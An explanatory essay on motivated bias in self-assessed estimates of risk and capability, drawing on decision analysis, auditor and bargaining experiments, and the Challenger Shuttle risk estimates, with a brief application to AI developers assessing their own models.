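# Motivated bias in self-assessed estimates of risk and capability, and how to reduce it

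## What motivated bias is and where it enters an estimate

Motivated bias is a distortion of judgement towards a result the estimator wants or away from one the estimator fears. It is common in estimates of cost, risk and performance, where nobody can look up the answer and the people who know most often work for an organisation that gains or loses depending on the estimate. For example, a builder bidding for a contract estimates the cost of the work, and an AI developer assesses whether its own model could help someone do serious harm. Decision analysts, who build formal models of choices under uncertainty, have written about the problem since the 1970s, mostly under the name "motivational bias".

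An estimator has a stake in an estimate if they could gain or lose something depending on the answer. The most obvious stake is money, but a career, standing among colleagues, loyalty to a team or fondness for a project can have the same effect. A stake is a reason to check the estimate, but it doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong.

### A release decision

Suppose a company wants to sell a new device. One of its engineers must first state the probability of a serious failure in the first year, and the company's rule allows release only if that probability is below 5%. The 5% is a decision threshold, the value of an estimate at which the required action changes. The engineer's unpressured belief, which is the probability the engineer would state if nothing depended on the answer, is 10%.

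Lowering the estimate helps the company only if it brings the number under the 5% threshold. An answer of 6% blocks the release just as 10% does, and going further below 5% gains nothing more. A slight bias is enough to change the outcome if the engineer honestly believes 5.5%, but an engineer who believes 40% would have to abandon that belief altogether. At 10%, the engineer has to halve the number, which several small adjustments can add up to.

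### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated bias | A distortion of judgement towards a result the estimator wants, or away from one the estimator fears | The engineer's unpressured belief is 10%; with the release at stake, the engineer submits 4%. |
| Cognitive bias | A systematic error of judgement that arises without any preference about the answer | Someone gives 3% to "the battery overheats" and 5% to "the battery overheats and catches fire", which is impossible. |
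| Sincere distortion | A biased estimate that its author believes | The engineer comes to think that 4% is right, and writes 4%. |
| Strategic misreporting | A stated estimate that differs from what its author believes | The engineer thinks 10% and writes 4%. |
| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur | Of 100 events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gave 10%, about 10 happen. |
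| Error of direction | Estimates that lie on one side of the truth on average | Ten projects cost 100 million each; the estimates averaged 75 million. |
| Error of width, or overprecision | Ranges too narrow for the estimator's real knowledge | An estimator expects 90 of 100 ranges to contain the true value; 55 do. |

An engineer who writes 4% on a form may have come to believe that figure (sincere distortion) or may privately believe 10% (strategic misreporting), and someone reading the form cannot tell which. The right response depends on which it is, because a penalty for lying gives the engineer a reason to write 10% only if they privately believe 10%.

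### Where the distinction comes from

The split between motivated and cognitive error goes back to decision analysis in the 1970s. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, set out how the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute obtained probabilities from experts: a trained interviewer took each expert through a structured interview, with techniques meant to reduce bias. The general name for a procedure of this sort is elicitation. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, the group's handbook, spelled out the two kinds of bias. (Spetzler had co-written its first version in 1973.)

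The handbook defines a motivational bias as a conscious or unconscious adjustment that a person makes to an answer because of the rewards they expect for different answers, whereas a cognitive bias comes from how the person processes information. The handbook illustrates intuitive error with distance. People use haze as a cue to how far away an object is, so they overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them under a clear sky, even when they have no preference about the answer. A hazy object still looks distant to someone who knows about the effect.

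Cognitive biases then got most of the attention. In their 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the mental shortcuts behind many errors in judging probability, errors distinct from wishful thinking and other motivational ones. Both men advised the Stanford group, and most of the handbook's chapter on bias is based on their work. Four decades later, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) wrote in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* that motivational biases were as important as cognitive ones but still much less studied.

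The line between motivational and cognitive bias is not always clear. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt count as motivational both the expert who deliberately gives an optimistic forecast for a preferred action and the software team whose time estimates are too short even when nobody gains by misstating them. The software team is a weak example, because if nobody presses the team or profits from the error, it may simply be bad reasoning about plans. The 1978 handbook lists "planning biases" with the cognitive ones.

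In the handbook, an error of direction is called a displacement bias, which moves the whole range of answers up or down, and an error of width is called a variability bias, which changes the range's shape, most often by making it too narrow. Narrowness is usually a cognitive error, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class overconfidence that way, but a stake can produce it too. Staël von Holstein and Matheson describe the expert who hides doubt because people expect someone in that position to know. The engineer in the release case might think that any figure from 3% to 25% is defensible and still report "between 8% and 12%". The motive need not be financial. Guidance on expert elicitation from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, notes that an expert who once took a strong public position may avoid giving a range wide enough to include the opponents' view.

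Staël von Holstein and Matheson measure bias against the person's own knowledge. They define a bias as a gap between what the person answers and an accurate description of what the person knows. By that standard, the engineer's 4% is biased because the engineer's knowledge supports 10%, whatever the true chance of failure. If the true chance happens to be 4%, the stake has moved the estimate closer to the truth by luck. Hahn and Harris (2014), in an overview of how psychologists use the word "bias", point out that statisticians have a balanced account of when being biased might be good. But this is little help to anyone relying on the engineer, because the stake pulls the estimate below 5% whether the device is safe or dangerous, so they can no longer use the estimate to tell which it is.

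### Five motivational biases

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call a bias motivational when the desirability or undesirability of events, consequences, outcomes or choices influences a judgement, and they list five such biases.

- *Affect.* A feeling for or against an outcome or an option taints the estimate. In studies of pandemics and man-made hazards, people tend to perceive benefits and harms as inversely related, so that a hazard they dislike seems both more dangerous and less useful.
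- *Confirmation.* A desire to confirm a belief makes people selective, without their noticing, in the evidence they gather and use. The examples come from medical diagnosis, judicial reasoning and science as well as from experiments.
- *Desirability of a positive event.* This is wishful thinking: people expect an outcome more because they want it. The evidence covers games of chance, experts' long-range forecasts, and the cost and duration of projects.
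- *Undesirability of a negative event.* Here a desire to be prudent about harm distorts the estimate, and the result is undue caution. Environmental risk analysts often do it on purpose, by choosing "conservative" models and values.
- *Desirability of an option.* The estimator shifts probabilities, consequences or the weights on different objectives so that a preferred choice comes out ahead.

Confirmation bias counts as motivated only when the person wants the hypothesis to be true. Someone can also favour evidence for a hypothesis simply because it came to mind first, which would be a cognitive bias in the sense of the table above.

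Undue caution deserves more attention than it usually gets because it compounds. If an analyst estimates a risk by multiplying four quantities and doubles each one to be safe, the result is sixteen times too high, even though each doubling may look reasonable on its own.

The release case falls mainly under the desirability of an option, because the pressure on the estimate comes from the engineer's wish to release. The engineer may also hope that no device ever fails, but that is a wish about an event. An engineer who wants to delay the release for a redesign has the same hope, yet gains by stating a high probability of failure.

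Montibeller and von Winterfeldt could cite experiments or studies of real forecasts for the other four biases, but for bias towards a favoured option they found "only anecdotal evidence". Their example was skewed estimates of probability and impact in risk assessments at Defra, the British environment ministry. So in 2015 the form of motivated bias that matters most when a company assesses its own product had the least evidence behind it. This reflects the research available then and doesn't show that the effect is small.

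They also judge that all motivational biases are hard to correct. By contrast, they say, most people who make a slip such as the impossible pair of battery probabilities in the table, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, accept the mistake and fix it when shown the logic. An engineer who has talked 10% down to 4% has usually broken no rule of probability, so there is no faulty step to point at. The judgement is plausible, but it rests more on experience than on trials, since they say remedies for motivational bias have hardly been tested.

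They also assume that organisations can handle the most obvious conflicts of interest by choosing experts who have none. That works for a public agency with many specialists to choose from, but much less well when the only people who understand a product are the people who built it.

### Where a stake can enter

Motivated bias can enter an estimate at several points, not just the final number. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt divide the estimation of an uncertain quantity into defining it, assessing its probabilities and combining the judgements, and they find that motivational bias can occur in all three steps. The choice of evidence should be treated as a separate point, and so should the decision threshold, which their scheme does not include. In the release case, bias at any one of these five points is enough to get the device onto the market.

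Motivated bias can enter through the definition of the question. Suppose that battery fires account for 6 of the engineer's 10 percentage points. If the company decides that a battery fire is the supplier's failure and so falls outside the question, the answer becomes 4%, even though the engineer's beliefs haven't changed. Vague wording leaves room for this. Staël von Holstein and Matheson propose checking whether a clairvoyant could give the value of the quantity without asking what the question means. "A serious failure" would fail this test. Bias can also affect the set of choices on offer, since people who prefer one option may leave out its rivals. Choosing between "release now" and "cancel" is a different decision from choosing between "release now" and "replace the battery first".

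Bias can enter next through the choice of evidence. Suppose the company has launched 30 comparable devices and 3 had a serious failure in the first year, a rate of 10%. Two of the three failures came from a group of 8 devices made at an old factory. Excluding that group as no longer relevant leaves 1 failure in 22, or about 4.5%. There may be good reasons to exclude it, but a person who wants to release the device will look for those reasons, and probably won't look for reasons to exclude launches that went well.

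Outright misreporting happens when someone states the number, but a milder bias can also enter at this step. An engineer who feels that anything between 4% and 16% would be reasonable has to report one figure, and can choose 4% without feeling that they lied.

With several estimators, someone has to combine their answers. If three engineers say 3%, 6% and 21%, the average is 10%. A manager who sets aside the 21% as an outlier gets 4.5%. When a group settles on a single answer through discussion, the discussion can push the group further in the direction its members already lean, which Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call group polarisation. A shared wish for a result can grow along with it. *Individual and group biases in value and uncertainty judgments* (2018) keeps the division of individual biases into cognitive and motivational, and treats group biases as an additional source of error.

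Motivated bias can also enter through the threshold. The engineer can write an honest estimate of 10%, and the company can decide that the limit for this kind of product ought to be 12%. How much risk to accept is a value judgement, so no fact about the device shows that 12% is wrong. The closest match in the 2015 scheme is the weighting of objectives, where people may adjust weights to favour the alternative they prefer. A threshold is most exposed to this bias when the people setting it already know the estimate.

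These distortions can also compound, so that several small ones produce a large error. If an estimate of 10% loses a fifth of its value at four successive points, it falls to 8%, 6.4%, 5.1% and finally 4.1%. A reviewer who examined only one of these reductions might well accept it.

### Why the pulls can run in opposite directions

A stake in success can bias an estimate upward or downward, so a reader cannot correct for it by always adjusting in the same direction. Staël von Holstein and Matheson give two examples. A project manager may overstate how well a new project will perform so that the funding continues. A sales manager may understate next year's sales because others will treat the forecast as a commitment and beating it looks good. These are illustrations from consulting practice, not measurements, but the same logic applies to any estimate that has more than one use.

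A company often has a reason to give customers and investors a high estimate of its product's capability, because capability helps sell the product. When a law or the company's own policy attaches duties to powerful products, it also has a reason to give a low estimate, which can help it avoid costly safeguards. For an AI developer, both incentives can apply to the same ability. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software is worth more to customers, but the developer may also have to tighten security, restrict who can use the model or delay the launch. Based on these incentives alone, we would expect a high estimate in the sales material and a low one in the safety assessment. How far developers give in to these incentives is an empirical question.

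Motives can push a risk estimate in either direction. The company in the release case gains from a low number. The engineer may not, if a failure would end their career and a delayed launch would only annoy some colleagues. PBL lists this among its reasons for motivational bias, since people who expect others to judge them by the outcome tend to be conservative. An engineer who believes 3% might then write 6% and block a release that the rule would have allowed at 3%. If the engineer who believes 10% doubles it out of caution and a manager halves it out of eagerness to sell, the form will show 10% even though both of them biased the estimate.

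## How a stake changes what people believe

An engineer who believes a risk is 10% and needs a figure below 5% can't decide to believe 4%. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the social psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be reasonable, and accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade an impartial observer. But their preference, she argued, affects which memories, rules and evidence they use to build that case. If she is right, sincere distortions come from a series of steps that each look sensible, and they can be larger when the evidence is vague.

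### From a preference to a belief

People with a stake in a question concentrate on evidence for the conclusion they would like to reach, as Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) explain in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Reading only one side also makes people more confident. In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students the arguments from one or both sides of a legal case and asked them to predict how a jury would vote. Students who had read one side leaned towards it and were more confident than those who had read both.

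People with a stake in a conclusion scrutinise unwelcome evidence more closely. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) by having students check their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper. The deficiency was fictitious and the strip could not change colour. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The second group took longer to accept the result and was more likely to repeat the test.

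Repeating a surprising test is sensible, but repeating only the tests with unwelcome results creates a bias, much as the engineer may look for reasons to exclude only the launches that went badly. The engineer will discover a faulty sensor that caused a test to fail, but not one that hid a failure in a test that passed. Correcting the first error while missing the second can make the estimate worse.

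A person with a stake can also stop looking once the answer suits them. Suppose there are several defensible ways to estimate the device's failure rate, and each has a one in five chance of giving a figure below 5%, which would allow release. An engineer who tries up to four methods and stops at the first figure below 5% gets such a figure 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴, if the analyses are independent), compared with 20% for an engineer who tries only one. Each analysis may be honest, but a reader who sees only the last one can't tell how many came before it.

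Vague criteria also make it easier for people to favour themselves. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis. Participants learned that one person had worked 7 hours and another 10, and that the 7-hour worker had received $25. Those who imagined themselves as the 10-hour worker thought, on average, that $35.24 would be fair pay for the longer shift, whereas those who imagined themselves as the 7-hour worker said $30.29. Paying both workers the same hourly rate would give the 10-hour worker $35.71, and paying them the same total would give $25, so both groups could defend their answer by a familiar rule of fairness. The engineer has the same kind of freedom in deciding what counts as "a serious failure" or "a comparable device".

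Memory adds to the effect. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, note that people more easily recall arguments they have already made. An auditor who has told a client how well the business could do will readily recall those reasons when judging whether it will survive. Unwelcome facts may also fade. The economist Florian Zimmermann found that bad feedback had much less effect on people's beliefs about themselves a month later.

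These steps can repeat from year to year. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is partly why the auditing firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In their account, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year, auditor and client are both hiding what they did. This account of Andersen is a hypothesis, but it describes how sincere distortion could turn into strategic misreporting without anyone planning it.

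### Auditors and hired agents

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a company had paid $200 million for a football team whose debts exceeded its assets by $12 million. The company recorded the whole $212 million difference between the price and the team's net assets as goodwill, an asset, even though some board members thought the team would probably never earn anything. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor.

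The auditors approved the company's accounting 29% of the time when the company had hired them and 21% of the time when the investor had. If the employer made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Each auditor also stated what the correct figures should be. Here the company's auditors were again more favourable to the company, but the reported probability of a chance result was about 8%, so this second finding is marginal. (The paper's test statistic would imply about 5%, but its averages and spreads fit the higher figure better.)

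The experiment may understate the effect. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction. Several worried that the firm's fate reflected on them. They also had no real client to please.

But the wording of the cases may have inflated the gap. In two of the five, only the investor's version included a request for an "objective" appraisal. The experiment also can't show whether the company's auditors were lenient or the investor's were strict, because every auditor worked for one side or the other.

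A real auditor has both a financial interest in the client and a relationship with it. To separate the two, Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 112 members of the public, aged 24 on average. They negotiated the sale of a small company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information. Each agent first reviewed their own buyer's or seller's valuation in a report that both the buyer and the seller saw. The agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter saw. Agents were told to make this valuation as impartial as possible, and they earned $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million.

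The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Paying the agents for accuracy, in a report their principal would never see, did not make the two groups agree.

The researchers also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, others earned more if their principal got a better price, and a third group could receive up to $10 in future business if the principal chose to give it. The pay scheme had no significant effect on the private valuations, but with only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, or about nine in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is good evidence that agents can be biased without a financial reason to favour their side, but much weaker evidence that the size of a financial stake doesn't matter.

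Pay did affect what the agents said publicly. About half of the agents on flat pay or performance pay endorsed their principal's valuation without changes, but only 17% of those hoping for future business did. Most of the changes this last group proposed moved the valuation further in the principal's favour.

A third experiment, again with 112 people, kept every agent on flat pay and varied how well the agents knew their principals. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $16.5 million on average and buyers' agents at $11.3 million. How well agents knew their principals made no significant difference. Agents who never met their principal leaned towards that principal's interest by an average of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but with so few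 people the difference could well be chance. The buyers and sellers also gave private valuations and had the same reason to be accurate, yet buyers averaged $11.0 million and sellers $18.4 million.

Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their biased valuations. That is the most natural reading, since reporting privately removed most of the reasons to misreport. But the agents had already taken a public position, and some may have repeated it in private to be consistent. A $3 reward may not have been enough to make them reconsider. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this explanation and reply that working professionals would feel even more pressure to be consistent. That is a fair point about how professionals will behave, but it doesn't show whether the agents believed their valuations.

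The agents on flat pay had nothing to gain from a high or low valuation, but working for one side was enough to bias them. So in the release case, paying the engineer a fixed salary with no launch bonus doesn't make the engineer neutral.

### Learning one's role before or after the evidence

In an experiment on when the bias enters, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995), pairs of people negotiated a settlement in a dispute based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each then privately predicted what a judge had awarded (it was $30,560), with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral person would consider fair.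 The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a sum. Delay cost both of them legal fees, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

The experimenters varied only the point at which people learned their roles. One group knew from the start who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant. The other group found out just before bargaining, after reading the testimony and making both judgments. The pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often.

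By the time they bargained, both groups had the same information and the same money at stake. A plaintiff who had just learned the role wanted a large payment as much as one who had known it for an hour. If negotiations failed only because of tough bargaining tactics, it should have made no difference when people learned their roles. The result suggests that a stake distorts judgment more if people have it while interpreting the evidence. The researchers think people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. People who had already written down a prediction may also have felt bound by it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, an estimate made before the stake appears is partly protected from bias.

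*Creating Convergence* summarises earlier work with the same case, in which plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as high as defendants did. In the paper's own 1997 experiment, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by about $6,600 on average in pairs that settled, and by $41,800 in pairs that did not. The experiment also tested whether listing the weaknesses of one's own case reduces the bias.

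The timing result has held up only partly. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller. Their Bayesian analysis, which used the new data to compare the original effect with no effect, largely favoured no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous. The direction of the effect has some support, but the size reported in 1995 is not reliable.

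In Hippel and Hoeppner's analysis, the way people weighed the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for all of the link between knowing one's role and failing to settle. This agrees with the conclusion of *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. The agreement is encouraging, but an explanation of how an effect works can't be more certain than the evidence that the effect exists. Also, in the 1995 procedure, people rated the importance of the arguments after they had bargained, so the bargaining may have influenced the ratings.

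### Whether the bias needs a motive

Some legal scholars doubt that role bias is motivated. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, had people act as prosecutor or defence counsel and later asked them to predict the court's ruling. The bias remained after they left the role, even though they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. Spamann (2024) takes this persistence as a reason to say "role-induced bias" rather than "motivated reasoning", because someone who has left the role no longer has a motive to distort.

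The rival explanation is coherence-based reasoning. People find it hard to hold conflicting evidence in mind, so they gradually reinterpret it until most of it supports whichever answer is ahead. This can happen to people with no stake in the answer. In experiments by Carlson and Russo, reported by Newswise, mock jurors recorded which side each piece of evidence favoured and which verdict they were leaning towards as they went through a case. They tended to read new evidence as supporting the side already in the lead. Choices can affect beliefs in the same way. Landeo (2009), in *Tort Reform, Disputes and Belief Formation*, recorded people's background beliefs before giving them a role in a lawsuit, and found that those beliefs had shifted after people committed to a choice in the bargaining.

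The persistence of the bias is consistent with both explanations. An engineer might read the evidence favourably because they wanted the release, and still believe that reading after leaving the company, when the motive that caused it had gone. The two explanations may also describe different parts of one process, in which a stake determines which answer a person first favours and the search for coherence then brings their view of the evidence into line with it. That would fit Kunda's account, in which people use ordinary reasoning to reach the conclusions they want.

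On both views, moving the engineer to an independent review team after a year on the product will not restore the judgement the engineer would have had without that year. Asking people to be impartial does not help much either. Engel and Glöckner describe an unpublished study in which Simon and colleagues assigned people to investigate a university cheating case for either the university or the student, and told them to be fair and objective. The assigned role still biased their judgement.

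### The dispute over wishful thinking

Wanting something to happen affects people's beliefs much less reliably than taking a side in a dispute does. Psychologists have often studied wishful thinking with a deck of cards. They tell participants what share of the cards are marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, then ask them to predict the next card. People predict a marked card more often when it would win them money.

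Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed this research in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). They found consistent support for wishful thinking in the card experiments but little elsewhere. In particular, they found little good evidence that desire raises the probabilities people state. Windschitl, Krizan and colleagues offered an explanation in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions* (2010). People may judge the odds realistically, but when they have to guess a single outcome, they guess the one they want. For example, a player who wants a marked card can know that the chance of drawing one is 50% and still predict it.

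Joachim Vosgerau raised a different objection in *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?* (2010). He argued that a stake makes an event seem more likely, whether the event is good or bad, because people mistake their excitement or anxiety for a sign that it will happen. On this view, a stake can make people pessimistic as easily as optimistic. But Laura de Molière and Adam Harris (2016) found no support for this explanation when they repeated his work using both the original designs and new ones. Vosgerau's criticism of simple wishful thinking may still be fair, but his alternative explanation is in doubt.

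More recent work has found wishful thinking when the evidence is more open to interpretation. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann et al., 2024) reports experiments in which people identified visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock. People were worse at identifying the patterns that they knew might bring a shock. The effect was stronger when the patterns were ambiguous, and higher pay for accuracy did not significantly reduce it.

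### Ambiguity, advocacy and experience

The two bodies of research conflict less than they first appear to. Players in a card experiment can see the odds, so they have no evidence to select or reinterpret. Participants in the lawsuit experiment had 27 pages of conflicting testimony and could reach different predictions without ignoring any of it. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) tested this more directly by having people negotiate under the threat of a costly strike. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favored itself, and this bias grew when the researchers added background information about the dispute or made a strike cost one side more than the other. So more information does not necessarily bring people with opposing stakes closer together, and may just give each side more evidence to choose from.

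The other obvious difference is advocacy. A litigant has to make a case and an agent has to serve a principal, but a card player doesn't have to argue that the next card will have a mark. Moore and colleagues suspect that answering to someone with known preferences matters more than money. They cite a 1996 study in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others within their own firm. The pressure need not be explicit, since nobody told the auditors in the 2010 experiment that they would have to justify their answers.

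It's less clear whether it matters who proposes the number first. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that people accept a biased figure from someone else more readily than they produce one themselves. If they're right, it's risky to let a client or manager propose the first figure. But in the 2010 auditor experiment, some auditors worked out their own figures before judging the company's and others judged the company's first, and the order made no significant difference.

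Experience doesn't seem to protect people from this bias. Neither age nor years in the job affected the auditors' answers, though most of the auditors were young and they averaged only five years in the job. *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995) found that people were over-optimistic about a likely legal outcome only when they were assigned a role they knew well. This may be because people who have spent years in a role know more arguments for that side.

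A company's estimate of its own product's risk resembles the lawsuit much more than the card game. The evidence is mixed, the terms are loosely defined, the estimators know what their employer prefers, and they have usually worked on the product long before anyone asks them for an estimate. This comparison is an inference, since none of these experiments involved engineers estimating a real failure rate. But the weak results from card games give such a company little reassurance.

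### Blindness to one's own bias

The agents in the company-sale experiments knew that their role had affected them. In the second experiment, they rated the bias in their private valuation at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (a powerful bias). But when Moore and colleagues asked for a dollar amount, the sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by only $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million.

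The paper compares these answers with the experts' $14 million, which works only if the experts were right. A simpler check is to compare the two groups of agents with each other. Both groups had read the same information, so their averages should have been about the same if their roles had no effect.

| Millions of dollars | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents' average private valuation | 17.6 | 16.5 |
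| Buyers' agents' average private valuation | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Gap between the two groups | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Part of the gap that the agents' own estimates of their bias would explain | 1.0 | 1.8 |

If every agent had corrected for the bias they admitted to, the gap would have shrunk by about an eighth in the second experiment and by a third in the third. Agents also overestimated their own accuracy. In the third experiment, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were that close.

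Knowing about the bias doesn't make people see it in themselves. When Babcock and Loewenstein told participants in the lawsuit experiment about it, the participants' predictions were just as biased as before. Babcock and colleagues report that the participants expected the other side to show the bias but seemed to think they were immune.

Professionals often respond in the same way. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite evidence that gifts from drug companies influence physicians, who strongly deny it. They also quote Gary Shamis, who spoke for a committee of the American accountants' institute at US Securities and Exchange Commission hearings in 2000: "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He may well have meant it, but a biased auditor could say the same thing sincerely.

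At those hearings the commissioners were looking for a "smoking gun", such as an email or memo in which an auditor knowingly agreed to slant an audit. The industry's lobbyists answered that nobody had produced evidence of a single audit tainted by an auditor's consulting work for the same client. But an auditor who believes a biased opinion has no reason to write such a memo, so an investigator can learn very little from its absence.

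## How to tell whether an estimate is biased

Without conclusive evidence of bias, a reviewer has to look for it by comparing the estimate with something else. Four comparisons are useful: with what later happened, with the estimates of people who have less at stake, with what the estimators say in private, and with the definitions and limits that applied before anyone knew the results. Only the comparison of private and public estimates can directly distinguish sincere distortion from strategic misreporting.

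### The sign of past errors

The first thing to check is whether an estimator's past errors mostly lie on one side of the truth. To measure this, divide each actual result by its estimate, take the natural logarithm, and average:

average signed error = mean of ln(actual / estimate)

Suppose a builder estimated three jobs at $100,000, $200,000 and $50,000, and they cost $150,000, $240,000 and $90,000. The ratios of actual to estimated cost are 1.5, 1.2 and 1.8, and their logarithms are 0.41, 0.18 and 0.59. The mean of the logarithms is about 0.39. Since e^0.39 is about 1.48, the jobs cost about 48% more than the builder estimated, on average.

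On a logarithmic scale, doubling and halving are errors of equal size. If one job costs twice its estimate and another costs half, the ratios of actual to estimated cost average 1.25, which looks like a 25% overrun. The logarithms of those ratios are 0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero. For costs, a positive average logarithm means the estimator was optimistic. For something people want more of, such as sales, optimism gives a negative average.

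Three overruns in a row are weak evidence that a builder's estimates are biased. A builder who was equally likely to estimate too high or too low would still see all three jobs run over one time in eight. Ten overruns out of ten would happen by luck only about one time in a thousand. But this assumes the jobs are independent, and a jump in the price of steel could raise the cost of all ten at once.

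Even a long run of errors in the same direction isn't enough to identify the cause. Planners with no stake in the outcome can forget to allow for bad weather. Selection can also create overruns even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three builders each bid what they honestly expect the work to cost, with typical errors of 20% in either direction. If the client always takes the lowest bid, the work will cost about 18% more than that bid on average, because the client keeps picking the builder who underestimated most. So the common overruns in public works don't by themselves show that planners slanted the figures.

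Motive becomes a better explanation for a person's errors when those errors change with what the person stands to gain or lose. If the engineer in the release case gives failure estimates that are too low for the company's own devices but about right for competitors' devices, general optimism doesn't explain the difference. Even then, a reviewer can't tell from the record whether the engineer believed the low figures.

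The formula doesn't work for the probability of a single event, which either happens or doesn't. A reviewer can instead add up the stated probabilities for many events and compare the total with the number that happened. A company that gives each of 50 devices a 4% chance of serious failure expects 2 failures. If the 4% figures are right and the failures are independent, the chance of 6 or more failures is only about 1.4%.

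### Two losses in 135 flights

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and NASA's management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

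The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. If the risk of loss was 1 in 100 on every flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of two or more losses was 1 − 0.99^135 − 135 × 0.01 × 0.99^134, or about 0.39. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million. The record almost rules out the managers' figure, but it doesn't prove the engineers right, because many other figures fit two losses equally well.

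NASA later estimated how dangerous its earlier shuttle flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the agency's latest risk model and the lessons of 30 years of flights. The risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after accidents had exposed its main causes. The model put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). Pearlman (2011) relayed slightly different figures from newspaper coverage of an internal NASA study: 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the Challenger accident.

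If those figures are right, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was also too low, by a factor of about ten. NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights, and had about a one in four chance of losing one or none.

Some of this error came from hidden hazards rather than motive. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis of the known risks would have given. With a real risk of 1 in 10, a careful analyst would have estimated about 1 in 50. Similarly, nuclear reactor cores have melted about four times as often as the first full risk study predicted. Hidden hazards can therefore explain a factor of five in the managers' error, but the managers' estimate was also about 2,000 times lower than a careful analyst's would have been.

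IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes several other estimates from safety reviews for a spacecraft that would carry plutonium on a Shuttle.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1979–82 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Robert Weatherwax, co-author of a 1983 study for the Air Force | 1 in 35 |
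| Working engineers, as Feynman reported them | About 1 in 100 |
| Contractor's study for NASA, 1988 | 1 in 78 |
| NASA's retrospective estimates for the early flights | 1 in 9 to 1 in 12 |
| Flight record, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

### Estimators with and without a stake

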